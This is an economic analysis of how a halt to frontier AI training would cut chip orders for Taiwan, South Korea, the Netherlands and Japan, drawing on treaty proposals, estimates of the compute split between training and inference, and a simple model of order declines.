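# What a halt to frontier AI training would cost the chip exporters: Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan

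## What a training-only halt would stop, and who sells the hardware

A training-only halt is a ban on training AI models above a set size. Companies could still run and sell the models they already have. No government has imposed such a halt. Supporters fear that more capable models could escape human control or help someone do great harm. In September 2026, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation that would slow the training of new models.

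A halt to frontier AI training would affect hardware suppliers as well as the companies that train models. Most of the specialised hardware that AI runs on comes from four economies. Taiwan makes the processors, South Korea makes most of the memory, and the Netherlands and Japan supply many of the machines and materials that both of them need. How much trade the four would lose, and whether their governments would fight a halt, accept it or ask for compensation, depends on two quantities that are easy to confuse: how much they sell to AI data centres, and how much of that they sell only because companies are training bigger models.

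### Training, inference and the work in between

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training is the computing that adjusts the parameters until the model performs well. Inference is the computing that runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, without changing the parameters.

Pre-training is the easiest stage to recognise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the initial phase, in which a model learns general patterns from large, general-purpose datasets. Pre-training runs for leading models have processed tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words) and lasted more than 100 days. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training one frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors that Nvidia sells for AI, while a handful can run the finished model. Chips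 also exchange far more data with one another during training than during inference (running a trained model), so with the methods of 2025, a cluster with slow cables between its chips could only be used for inference.

If AI development consisted of pre-training followed by inference, a halt would be simple to define. Three other kinds of work spoil this.

Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, the refinement of a model after pre-training. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and only adjusting the parameters is training in the strict sense. The two alternate within one job on the same set of machines.

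Synthetic data is material that one model writes to train another. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can replace real data in pre-training, although mixing the two has sometimes made training five to ten times faster without improving the final result. Synthetic data has also proved useful in post-training. A chip does the same kind of work whether a model is writing algebra problems for its successor or for a schoolchild.

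Laboratories also run research experiments, which are small training runs that test an idea before they commit a large cluster to it. Each may fall below any threshold a treaty would set. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic continued smaller research when it postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model from November 2026 to January, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that this research would make up for part of the delay.

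A halt could stop only the largest training runs, or also the research computing around them (experiments, trial runs and synthetic data). The difference matters a good deal to chip exporters because research computing uses many chips of its own. The boundary between training and inference may also move. Barnett points out that "reasoning" models gain ability when they run for longer, so inference can now provide some of the improvement that used to come only from training.

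### What the proposals prohibit

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that believes the present course of AI threatens human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty of fifteen articles, to be led by the United States and China. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Article IV would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

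These limits are deliberately set below the present frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the proposed ceiling. Companies could keep running those models but could not train them again.

The draft defines training to include reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, well under the ceiling, so a cap on training alone would not stop capabilities from advancing. Article VIII therefore also restricts research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips and advances in manufacturing them. A technical body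 would decide which of this work governments must monitor and which they must prohibit.

That last provision matters more to the four exporters than anything in the article on training, since much of what TSMC and ASML sell is the next generation of chipmaking. Other clauses reach them directly:

- Inspectors would follow every AI chip from the making of its memory and processor to its installation. Plants that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.
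- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to sit in a declared, monitored facility. Operators would have to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and this would stop inference too.
- Sales of AI chips between member states would normally go through. Sales of the machines that make them would need the consent of the Executive Council, which at first has two members, the United States and China. Either could block a Dutch or Japanese shipment.
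- The Council could cap the world's yearly output of AI chips, leaving room to replace old ones and for "modest expansion for approved applications".

The output cap could do far more damage than the training ban. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, reproduced by Stanford HAI, the cumulative supply of AI computing capacity rose from about 6.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 17.1 million at the end of 2025, an addition of roughly 10 million in one year. If a chip lasts five years, replacing a stock of that size would take about 3.4 million H100-equivalents a year. A cap set near that level would therefore cut shipments by roughly two thirds, whether or not the chips were being used for training.

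Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its diplomatic position makes ordinary membership in the treaty awkward, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They propose copying its arrangement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international inspectors under a trilateral agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement for AI would give Taiwan obligations but no vote. It would also need to specify whether Taiwan counts as a member for trade, because under the draft, sales of chipmaking machines to anyone outside the treaty would be denied by default, and TSMC cannot expand without those machines. Scher and colleagues do expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join the Council, a description that fits all four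 exporters well.

*The Closing Window* describes a shorter version of the same plan. Barnett works at the same institute and builds on the earlier draft, so the two texts are not independent support for this design. He keeps the ceiling on training, monitored data centres, tracking of new chips and limits on research, and he allows inference on existing models unless one is catastrophically dangerous. In that case, governments would also have to monitor inference, even on quite small clusters.

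Other authors put the restriction elsewhere. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would build limits into chips and add registries, export controls and production quotas. A working paper of October 2026, which some of its authors summarise in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, proposes a "hardwired pause". Factories would have to switch from chips that can train frontier models to chips that can only run approved ones, while data centres phased out the old stock. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use "pacing" to mean a looser restriction, control over when developers may build systems above a given level of capability.

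The training-only halt leaves out the output caps, the veto on machine sales and the limits on chip research. Nvidia could keep designing faster chips, ASML could ship to any customer that existing export controls allow, and data centres could buy as many chips as inference revenue would pay for. The ban would cover reinforcement learning and fine-tuning above the size limit. Small experiments and synthetic data would stay legal, though a laboratory barred from building its next model would have much less reason to pay for them.

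A halt this narrow would probably not hold back AI for long, given the leakage argument above. It is still the right case to start from for estimating what training is worth to the exporters, because if TSMC's orders collapsed under the full treaty, it would be unclear whether the ban on training or the cap on output had caused it.

### The route of one AI chip

Nvidia designs its Blackwell processors in the United States and has them made abroad, as Google and Amazon do with their own AI chips. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. In recent years the company has kept well over half of its sales revenue as gross profit, leaving the smaller part for its foreign suppliers to share.

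Printing the finest patterns on a chip requires EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light and are sold only by ASML in the Netherlands. Shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint. The machines use mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment and materials. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO produce the silicon discs, or wafers. JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which the pattern forms, and Tokyo Electron builds the machines that spread and develop it.

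TSMC then turns the blank wafer into processors over several months. Scher and colleagues put the company's share of the market for the most advanced logic chips at around 90%, and in 2025 they judged that only two or three plants could run the process used to make most AI chips.

The processor is useless without data, which arrives from high-bandwidth memory (HBM): memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor, so that data has a short, wide path to travel. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. (Stanford HAI list SK Hynix with Nvidia among firms that design chips without manufacturing them. That is a slip, as SK Hynix makes memory in its own plants.)

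TSMC's advanced packaging, CoWoS, places the processor and its HBM stacks on a single base that carries thousands of fine connections between them. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then mount the packages on boards and build the servers in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States.

The main sources of income for the four economies look like this:

| Step | Taiwan | South Korea | Netherlands | Japan |
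|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | – | – | ASML: EUV and older lithography machines, plus servicing | Tokyo Electron: coating and etching machines; Advantest: chip testers |
| Materials | – | – | – | Silicon wafers and photoresist |
| Processor | TSMC: a price per finished wafer | Samsung: a small foundry business | – | – |
| HBM | – | SK Hynix and Samsung: a price per stack | – | – |
| Packaging | TSMC and ASE: packaging and testing fees | – | – | Ibiden: the boards under the package |
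| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron: an assembly margin | – | – | – |

Any sum based on such a table can mislead for two reasons. First, a company's sales can differ from its country's earnings because companies also produce abroad. TSMC began production in the United States in 2025, and Micron, an American firm, makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. Second, trade statistics count some parts more than once. Taiwan's export figures include the full price of a server, even if it contains Korean memory that Taiwan imported.

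TSMC, the memory makers and the materials suppliers earn money on each chip shipped. ASML and Tokyo Electron earn most of theirs when customers add or upgrade capacity, so their sales depend more on how fast chip output grows than on how large it already is.

### Total AI exposure and halt loss

Total AI exposure means all the sales of a firm or country that depend on AI data centres. Halt loss means the part of those sales that a training-only halt would remove. With invented numbers for a memory maker:

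- Total AI exposure: of every $100 in sales, $40 comes from AI data centres.
- Halt loss: if the halt removed a quarter of those data-centre orders, the firm would lose $10.

Quoting the $40 as the cost of a halt would overstate it fourfold. The mistake is easy to make because company accounts often show something close to the $40 figure but cannot show the $10 one. A data-centre operator can train a model on a rack of Nvidia servers in March and use it to answer customers' questions in April, and the firms that made the wafers and the memory are paid the same either way.

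## How much AI computing goes to training

The exporters' losses from a halt would depend on the share of AI computing that goes to training, which nobody measures worldwide. Cloud companies do not publish how their chips are used. The available estimates come from consultancies and market researchers, who model the figures or take them from other sources.

### Four published splits

Deloitte expects inference to account for roughly two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. Three other firms split more specific quantities between training and inference. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* splits data centres' power demand, Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) splits customers' spending, and TrendForce's *Aggressive Procurement of NVIDIA GB and Rubin Racks by North American CSPs* (2026) splits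 the year's AI server shipments.

| Source | Unit | Training | Inference | Method | Author's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | "Compute", undefined | 2025: half; 2026: a third | 2025: half; 2026: two-thirds | Borrowed figures for 2023 and 2025, own forecast for 2026 | Advises companies on AI investment |
| McKinsey | Gigawatts (GW) | 2025: 23.1 (53%) | 2025: 20.9 (47%) | Own model of data-centre demand | Advises companies on AI investment |
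| Futurum Group | Dollars | 2025: $16.3bn (41%) | 2025: $23.1bn (59%) | Own sizing of the market | Sells the forecast to technology vendors |
| TrendForce | Servers | 2026: 55% | 2026: most of the rest | Own estimate of shipments | Sells market data to the hardware industry |

Deloitte's figure has the weakest support. It cites the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), an article by Rodrigo Liang, who runs the chip company SambaNova. Liang wrote in January 2025 that training had outweighed inference by about two to one in 2023, and that an "emerging consensus" expected the two to be equal in 2025. He gave no data for either claim, and Deloitte reported the second, a prediction, as something that had already happened. SambaNova advertises hardware that needs a fraction of the power of GPUs, so Liang stood to gain if people believed inference would soon strain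 the grid. The ratio may still be roughly right despite the lack of data.

Futurum counts only the training and inference that cloud companies sell as managed services, so it would exclude a model that Google trains on its own chips. It puts the whole training market at $16.3 billion for 2025. OpenAI alone spent that much on cloud computing that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

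Power is a better unit here because a chip draws electricity whatever it is doing. But McKinsey associates training with large campuses and inference with sites near cities, although the same racks can do either job. The server count has the same problem. Nvidia markets its flagship GB and VR racks for both training and inference, so TrendForce's 55% describes the type of machine and is weak evidence of its use. A count of AI servers also misses inference run on general-purpose servers. TrendForce expects Google and Microsoft to buy more of these for inference (*Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026*, 2026).

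TrendForce also forecasts that the training capacity of the five largest American cloud companies will grow by 56% in 2026 and their inference capacity by 122%. This looks like a rapid move towards inference, but both numbers describe the same Nvidia racks. TrendForce rates them for training by their speed with 16-bit numbers and for inference by their speed with 4-bit numbers, where the newest chips have improved most. (The totals in the release must contain a slip. It puts training capacity in 2025 at just over 9 exaFLOPS, or 9 × 10^18 operations per second, which about 9,000 H100s could supply.)

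The definition of training can change the split as much as the choice of units. Deloitte cites an Nvidia estimate that post-training takes 30 times as much computing in aggregate as training the original model, but does not say whether it counts post-training as training. That choice could reverse the ratio. The published training shares for 2025 range from 41% to 53%, but their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. They all also include training unrelated to frontier models.

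### What the five leading developers use

Epoch AI approaches the problem from the other end. It estimates how many chips each leading developer has at its disposal, which gives a base for asking what those developers do with them. Its unit is the H100-equivalent: it adds up the rated speed of all the chips at 8-bit arithmetic and divides by the speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025, covering research, training and inference together:

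| Developer | Median, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own disclosure of 1.9 GW of capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
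| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements about its data centres |

The OpenAI figure is the most reliable of the large ones. Epoch AI divides the company's 1.9 GW among the mix of chips Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded, then converts each type's share from watts to computing speed, which gives 1.74 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill and the rental price of chips gives a similar result, 1.64 million.

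The figure for Anthropic's capacity comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had a motive to understate a competitor's capacity. But Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere, so a total above one million is plausible.

It is hard to tell how much of Google's and Meta's computing goes to their AI laboratories. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind gets 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, but acknowledges that this involves "significant guesswork". Meta also uses its chips to choose posts and advertisements, and its laboratory's share could be anywhere from a third to four-fifths.

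The medians add up to 6.1 million. The world total needed to turn that into a share is also uncertain, because chips spend weeks or months in warehouses and unfinished data centers after the seller has recorded the sale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reproduced from an earlier count. About 16 million were running by then if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

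OpenAI's 1.7 million was therefore between 11% and 14% of the working total, which Epoch AI gives as a range of 10 to 15%. The five developers together had 38% of the total if it was 16 million. With the longer delay, their share rises to about 47%, after allowing for the smaller working stock at Google and Meta. Both figures are consistent with the newsletter's conclusion that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing.

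The rest of the world's AI chips ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' language models, openly published models, image and video generators, and scientific software. They also ran some of the leading developers' models. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models from chips that the table leaves out, and there are up to a quarter as many of these as OpenAI used. Those chips do inference, so leaving them out does not lower an estimate of how much computing goes to training.

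### Inside a developer's computing budget

A developer uses its computing both to serve customers and for research and development (R&D), and only a small part of the R&D computing goes into the run that produces a finished model. The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports, the company spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference that year, plus research computing whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and estimated that research computing cost $2 billion in 2024, which brings R&D to $5 billion, or 74% of OpenAI's computing spending. The reports drew on documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

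In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models took only 9.6% of the company's $5 billion in R&D compute spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D computing before listing in Hong Kong. Both companies' budgets were a small fraction of OpenAI's.

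To get these percentages, Denain and Wu divide the number of operations a model needed by the speed its chips probably achieved, then multiply the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The margins of error are wide. For GPT-4.5, the largest item in OpenAI's total, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, which would cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion at those prices. The higher figure would bring final runs to nearly a quarter of OpenAI's R&D computing, but the number of chips, the duration and the price would all have to be at the top of their ranges.

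Spending is only a rough guide to how much computation is done, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a final training run. This hardly matters for a chip exporter, because idle chips have still been sold.

As OpenAI's customers multiplied, the share of its computing that went to R&D fell to about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At Anthropic, the R&D share rose. Its IPO prospectus of October 2026 reports $8.95 billion of computing costs for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of these costs, down from 44%, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%, up from 52%. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period.

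This counts against the expectation that training will dwindle as AI finds paying customers. A developer with more revenue can also afford more research. Anthropic's split between research and other costs calls for some caution, because the company was about to sell shares, and every dollar it books as research makes its customers look cheaper to serve. Anthropic says it runs its computing as one shared pool but does not explain how it divides the costs.

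Some of the computing that AI companies use internally is also inference, which a halt would permit, such as when Anthropic's engineers have Claude write code. This use is probably growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

### Low, middle and high shares

Estimating how much computing a halt would idle also requires the share of computing that the five developers together used for R&D at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share was about 50%. Anthropic's must have been near 59%, halfway between its figures for early 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI tentatively infers from Alphabet's accounts that DeepMind used about 1 million of its 1.58 million H100-equivalents for R&D, or 63%. Weighted by size, these three average 57%. SpaceXAI's share was probably higher, since it seems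 to have spent more on research computing than on inference in 2024. No comparable figure exists for Meta's laboratory. For the five together, 60% is a fair assumption.

| Case | What stops | Multiplication | Share of world AI computing idled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Final runs of frontier models | 38% × 60% × 10% | 2% |
| Middle | All training and research at the five developers | 38% × 60% | 23% |
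| High | The same, plus all training elsewhere | 38% × 60% + 62% × 41% | 48% |

The low share applies if a halt stops only the final training runs and laboratories keep experimenting as before, which seems unlikely to last. The low share would be 5% if final runs took 22.6% of R&D, as at MiniMax, instead of 10%, as at OpenAI. It may also rise over time because, according to another Epoch AI analysis, available computing has grown faster than the largest training runs, leaving room for much bigger ones.

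The middle share is the best single estimate for a halt that lasts more than a few months. It ranges from 19% to 31% if R&D takes 50% to 66% of the developers' computing and they have 38% to 47% of the world total. Leaving out frontier-scale training at Chinese companies, Microsoft and Amazon makes the estimate too low, while counting internal inference as research makes it too high. The estimate also assumes that laboratories would give up the research that the law still allowed.

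The high share, 48%, requires a training figure for the other 62% of the world's chips, and none exists. The calculation uses Futurum Group's 41% instead, on the reasoning that companies buying managed services resemble the users outside the five laboratories more than they resemble OpenAI. The result is close to McKinsey's 53%, but both figures are too rough to confirm each other. Much of the training in that 62% would also be below any plausible size limit, so 48% is best read as an upper limit on the share of computing a halt would stop. For example, a firm adapting an open model to its own documents is training, but a treaty aimed at superintelligence would not need to stop it.

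If training halted, owners could use the idle chips to serve paying customers, so none of the three is a forecast of lost chip orders. Anthropic says that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its computing capacity.

### Projections to 2030

Forecasters expect training to keep growing but to make up a smaller share of AI computing. McKinsey forecasts that training's power demand will rise from 23.1 GW in 2025 to 62.2 GW in 2030, while its share of AI power demand falls from 53% to 40%. Futurum Group expects spending on training to rise from $16.3 billion to $42.2 billion, while its share of spending falls from 41% to 28%.

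The leading developers may come to use a much larger share of the world's AI computing. OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly 15 to 20% of working AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives what it calls a naïve illustration, in which the two quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples. Starting from 20%, they would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. This is not a firm forecast, because the two companies would soon be limited by how fast the whole industry can build, and capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

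The two trends roughly cancel out. If OpenAI and Anthropic held 80% of the world's computing in 2030 and spent 28 to 40% of it on training, a halt would idle 22 to 32% of the total, about the same as the middle share for 2025. More efficient inference could raise or lower that figure. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing grew 2.6-fold, so each chip now serves more requests. That could free chips for research, or it could lower the price of inference enough that customers use more of it.

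Even a constant share would mean many more chips each year. At the end of 2025, 23% of the working total was about 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected the world's stock to roughly triple again in 2026, which would raise that 23% to about 11 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

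## How a fall in training becomes a fall in chip orders

If a halt idled 23% of the world's AI chips, chip orders would probably fall by more than 23% in the first year. Exporters would lose orders for new training chips and also some orders for inference chips, because each idle training chip switched to inference would let someone put off buying a new one.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the world has 100 AI chips, 35 for training and 65 for inference. It expects to need 200 in a year, in the same proportions, so it plans to buy 100. Then a halt stops all training. Inference will still need 130 chips by the end of the year, but the 35 training chips can now be used for it, so buyers already have 100 and need only 30 more. Chip orders fall by 70%, even though training used only 35% of the chips.

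### The first year and the second

The same sum works for other shares and other rates of growth. Call the installed stock 1. Let s be training's share of it, and let g be the factor by which the needed stock would have grown in a year (2 in the example). Without a halt, buyers need g by the end of the year and have 1, so they buy g − 1. With a halt, they need only the inference part, (1 − s) × g, so they buy (1 − s) × g − 1. The difference is s × g. As a share of planned purchases:

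First-year fall = s × g / (g − 1), capped at 100%

The cap is needed because purchases cannot fall below zero. The formula assumes that the halt begins on the first day of the year, that every training chip switches to inference at once, that no chips wear out, and that inference grows as fast as it would have without the halt.

The fall in chip purchases equals s + s / (g − 1). The first term is the new chips that companies would have bought for training. The second is the new chips no longer needed for inference because it can run on training's old ones. This term grows as g gets smaller, since a slower-growing market takes longer to absorb the old chips. With s at 35%, purchases fall by 50% if g is 3.3 (the growth in world AI computing in Stanford's 2026 index), by 70% if g is 2, and by 100% if g is 1.5.

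By the second year, inference is using all the old training chips, and any further growth requires new ones. Purchases that year would have been g × (g − 1) without the halt and are now (1 − s) × g × (g − 1), so the halt reduces them by exactly s, or 35%. (At g = 1.5 the reduction is 38%, because a few of the freed chips are still idle when the second year begins.) Orders would stop completely after the halt until inference needed more than the idle chips could supply, then resume at 65% of the planned level. The gap would last a little over four months at g = 3.3, seven and a half months at g = 2 and nearly thirteen months at g = 1.5.

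All of this is illustration. The 35% is a round number about halfway between the middle and high shares worked out above, 23% and 48%. With the other shares the formula gives:

| Share of computing idled | First year, g = 3.3 | First year, g = 2 | First year, g = 1.5 | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (low) | 3% | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| 23% (middle) | 33% | 46% | 69% | 23% |
| 35% | 50% | 70% | 100% | 35% (38% at g = 1.5) |
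| 48% (high) | 69% | 96% | 100% | 48% (77% at g = 1.5) |

If laboratories gave up only their final training runs, chipmakers would lose few orders. In the other rows, the growth rate affects orders about as much as the share does.

### How fast the stock would have grown

Stanford took its growth factor of 3.3 from Epoch AI, which fitted a trend to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter since 2022 and gives a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. That factor measures growth in sales, but the formula requires growth in the stock. The two matched for a while. In the series that Stanford HAI reproduces, the stock rose from 4.98 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2024 to 16.54 million a year later, which is also a factor of 3.3.

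The trend includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in the rush that followed ChatGPT. Since 2024 their growth has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and its *AI chips* puts the growth of total capacity over the latest year at 2.6-fold.

A halt would cut into purchases that have not happened yet, so g has to be a forecast. The best guide is what the largest buyers plan to spend. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending plans of the first four:

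| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

These sums include more than chips. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter went to businesses other than its cloud division, and Google put 35% of its technical spending into data-centre buildings. The total also mixes two periods, since Microsoft's $170 billion is for the year to June 2027, according to the Taiwanese news report *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (UDN).

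For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion, barring serious "pacing" of the AI market. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion, though the bank may be counting more than four companies.

Calculating g from chip spending also requires the rate at which performance per dollar improves. Epoch AI finds that each year since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance after inflation, or 45% more in ordinary dollars. A stock that grew 2.6-fold in a year added 62% of its capacity in that year. If chip spending now rises by 59%, as Bank of America's figure implies, the next year's additions will be 2.3 times as large, so g will be about 2.4. Fitzgerald's $1 trillion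 gives a g of 2.2. Even flat spending gives 1.9, because the chips keep improving.

Chip spending would have to fall by more than 40%, for reasons other than a halt, to bring g down to 1.5. The alarming column in the table therefore shows a halt during a slump. A halt in 2027 would more likely interrupt a boom, unless lenders had already become unwilling to keep financing it.

Limited factory capacity may slow growth a little. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging rose about 2.6-fold in 2024, to between 35,000 and 40,000 wafers a month, but less than doubled in 2025. More computing power per wafer partly offsets this slowdown, and a g of 2.4 still looks reasonable.

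At that rate and the middle share, first-year purchases fall by 39%. They fall by 60% if the share is 35%, and by 82% at the high share. In the 39% case, orders stop for about three and a half months, then resume at 77% of the planned level. Real buyers would cut orders more gradually, partly because they have signed supply contracts. Sales of chipmaking machines would swing more sharply because they depend on growth in chip output.

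The 39% is a fall from what buyers had planned to spend in 2027, not from what they spent in 2026. On the Bank of America path, buyers would spend close to $160 on chips in 2027 for every $100 they spent in 2026. With the halt, they would spend a little under $100. Suppliers would sell about as much as in 2026, but they would have built factories to produce a good deal more.

### Who would use the idle chips

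Several of the formula's assumptions lead it to overstate the fall in chip orders. The most important is that inference customers already have all the computing they want. If they do not, some of the chips freed from training would go to customers who would otherwise have gone without, and would not replace new orders.

The halt would cost chipmakers nothing in the first year if customers were ready to use s / (1 − s) more inference than they would have had without it, where s is training's share of computing. That is 30% more at the middle estimate of s, which is conceivable, but 92% more at the high estimate. If customers wanted only 10% more, the fall in chip orders at the middle estimate would shrink from 39% to 26%.

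Plenty of evidence points to a chip shortage. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls chip production a "binding constraint" on the growth of AI computing and notes that new factories take years to build. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that the price of renting an H100, a chip launched in 2022, has risen by around 30% since the previous November, because customers who cannot get newer models are settling for older ones. Amazon had nearly sold out of its Trainium2 chips by April 2026. Microsoft spent less than it had forecast in the third quarter and blamed outside cloud companies for delivering capacity late. As recently as November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) described demand as outstripping supply.

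It is less clear that inference is causing the shortage. Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause of the tight supply and higher rents, and both companies spend half or more of their computing on research and development. A halt would remove that demand and free the chips on the same day. Analysts could then use rents to estimate how much of the demand had come from customers rather than the laboratories themselves.

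Falling rents would make inference cheaper and attract some new customers. Their extra use has the same effect in the formula as unmet demand, so 10% more use would also reduce the fall in chip orders to 26%. But lower rents also make new chips a worse investment, so cheap inference could keep old chips busy without producing many orders.

Better software could also reduce the number of chips needed to run existing models. Meta told investors in October that its Muse model was very expensive to run, and that it expected to improve the model's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. If it succeeds, Meta will need far fewer chips to run Muse unless people use it far more. A training-only halt would permit this kind of work, and engineers who could not train a successor would have more time for it.

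So far, use has grown fast enough to offset such gains. Google's models were processing almost 32 billion tokens a minute by autumn 2026, four times as many as a year earlier, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, an Israeli news report. Google's capital spending still more than doubled over the same period. But Google also released new models during that year, which it could not do under a halt.

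Some training clusters might be poor at inference, which would hurt their owners but help the chipmakers, because chips that cannot serve customers do not replace new ones. If half the freed computing were useless for inference, the first-year fall would be 31%, and if all of it were useless, 23%. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, finds that AI agents' long conversations fill up the high-bandwidth memory, and that the overflow has to move quickly to other kinds of memory and between machines. A cluster bought for training may not have enough memory or storage for that, although its fast cables would help.

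Companies would probably find other uses for most of their training chips. Nvidia sells the same racks for training and running models, and the large cloud companies that own most of the world's AI computing rent it out as a business. AI developers can also rent chips to rivals. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI had built for itself, and part of its successor. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

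Owners also replace chips that wear out, whether or not anyone is training. If they retired a fifth of the stock each year, planned purchases would be larger and the halt would cut them by a smaller share, about 35%. That figure overstates how much retirement would soften the fall, because in a stock that triples every year, chips more than five years old make up less than 1% of the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its estimates because they probably make so little difference. Rising rents for H100s also suggest that owners are keeping old chips running. Retirement would matter more in a slump. With s at 35% and g at 1.5, retiring a fifth of the stock each year would reduce the first-year fall from 100% to 75%.

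### If inference slows down too

The assumption that flatters the chipmakers is that inference would keep growing at its old pace. If it grows by a smaller factor, h, the first-year fall becomes (g − (1 − s) × h) / (g − 1). This is the most sensitive part of the whole calculation:

| Change to the 39% case | First-year fall |
|---|---|
| Customers use 10% more inference, because of a backlog or lower prices | 26% |
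| Half the freed computing is useless for inference | 31% |
| Owners retire a fifth of the stock | 35% |
| No change | 39% |
| Inference doubles instead of growing 2.4-fold | 61% |
| Inference grows by half | 89% |

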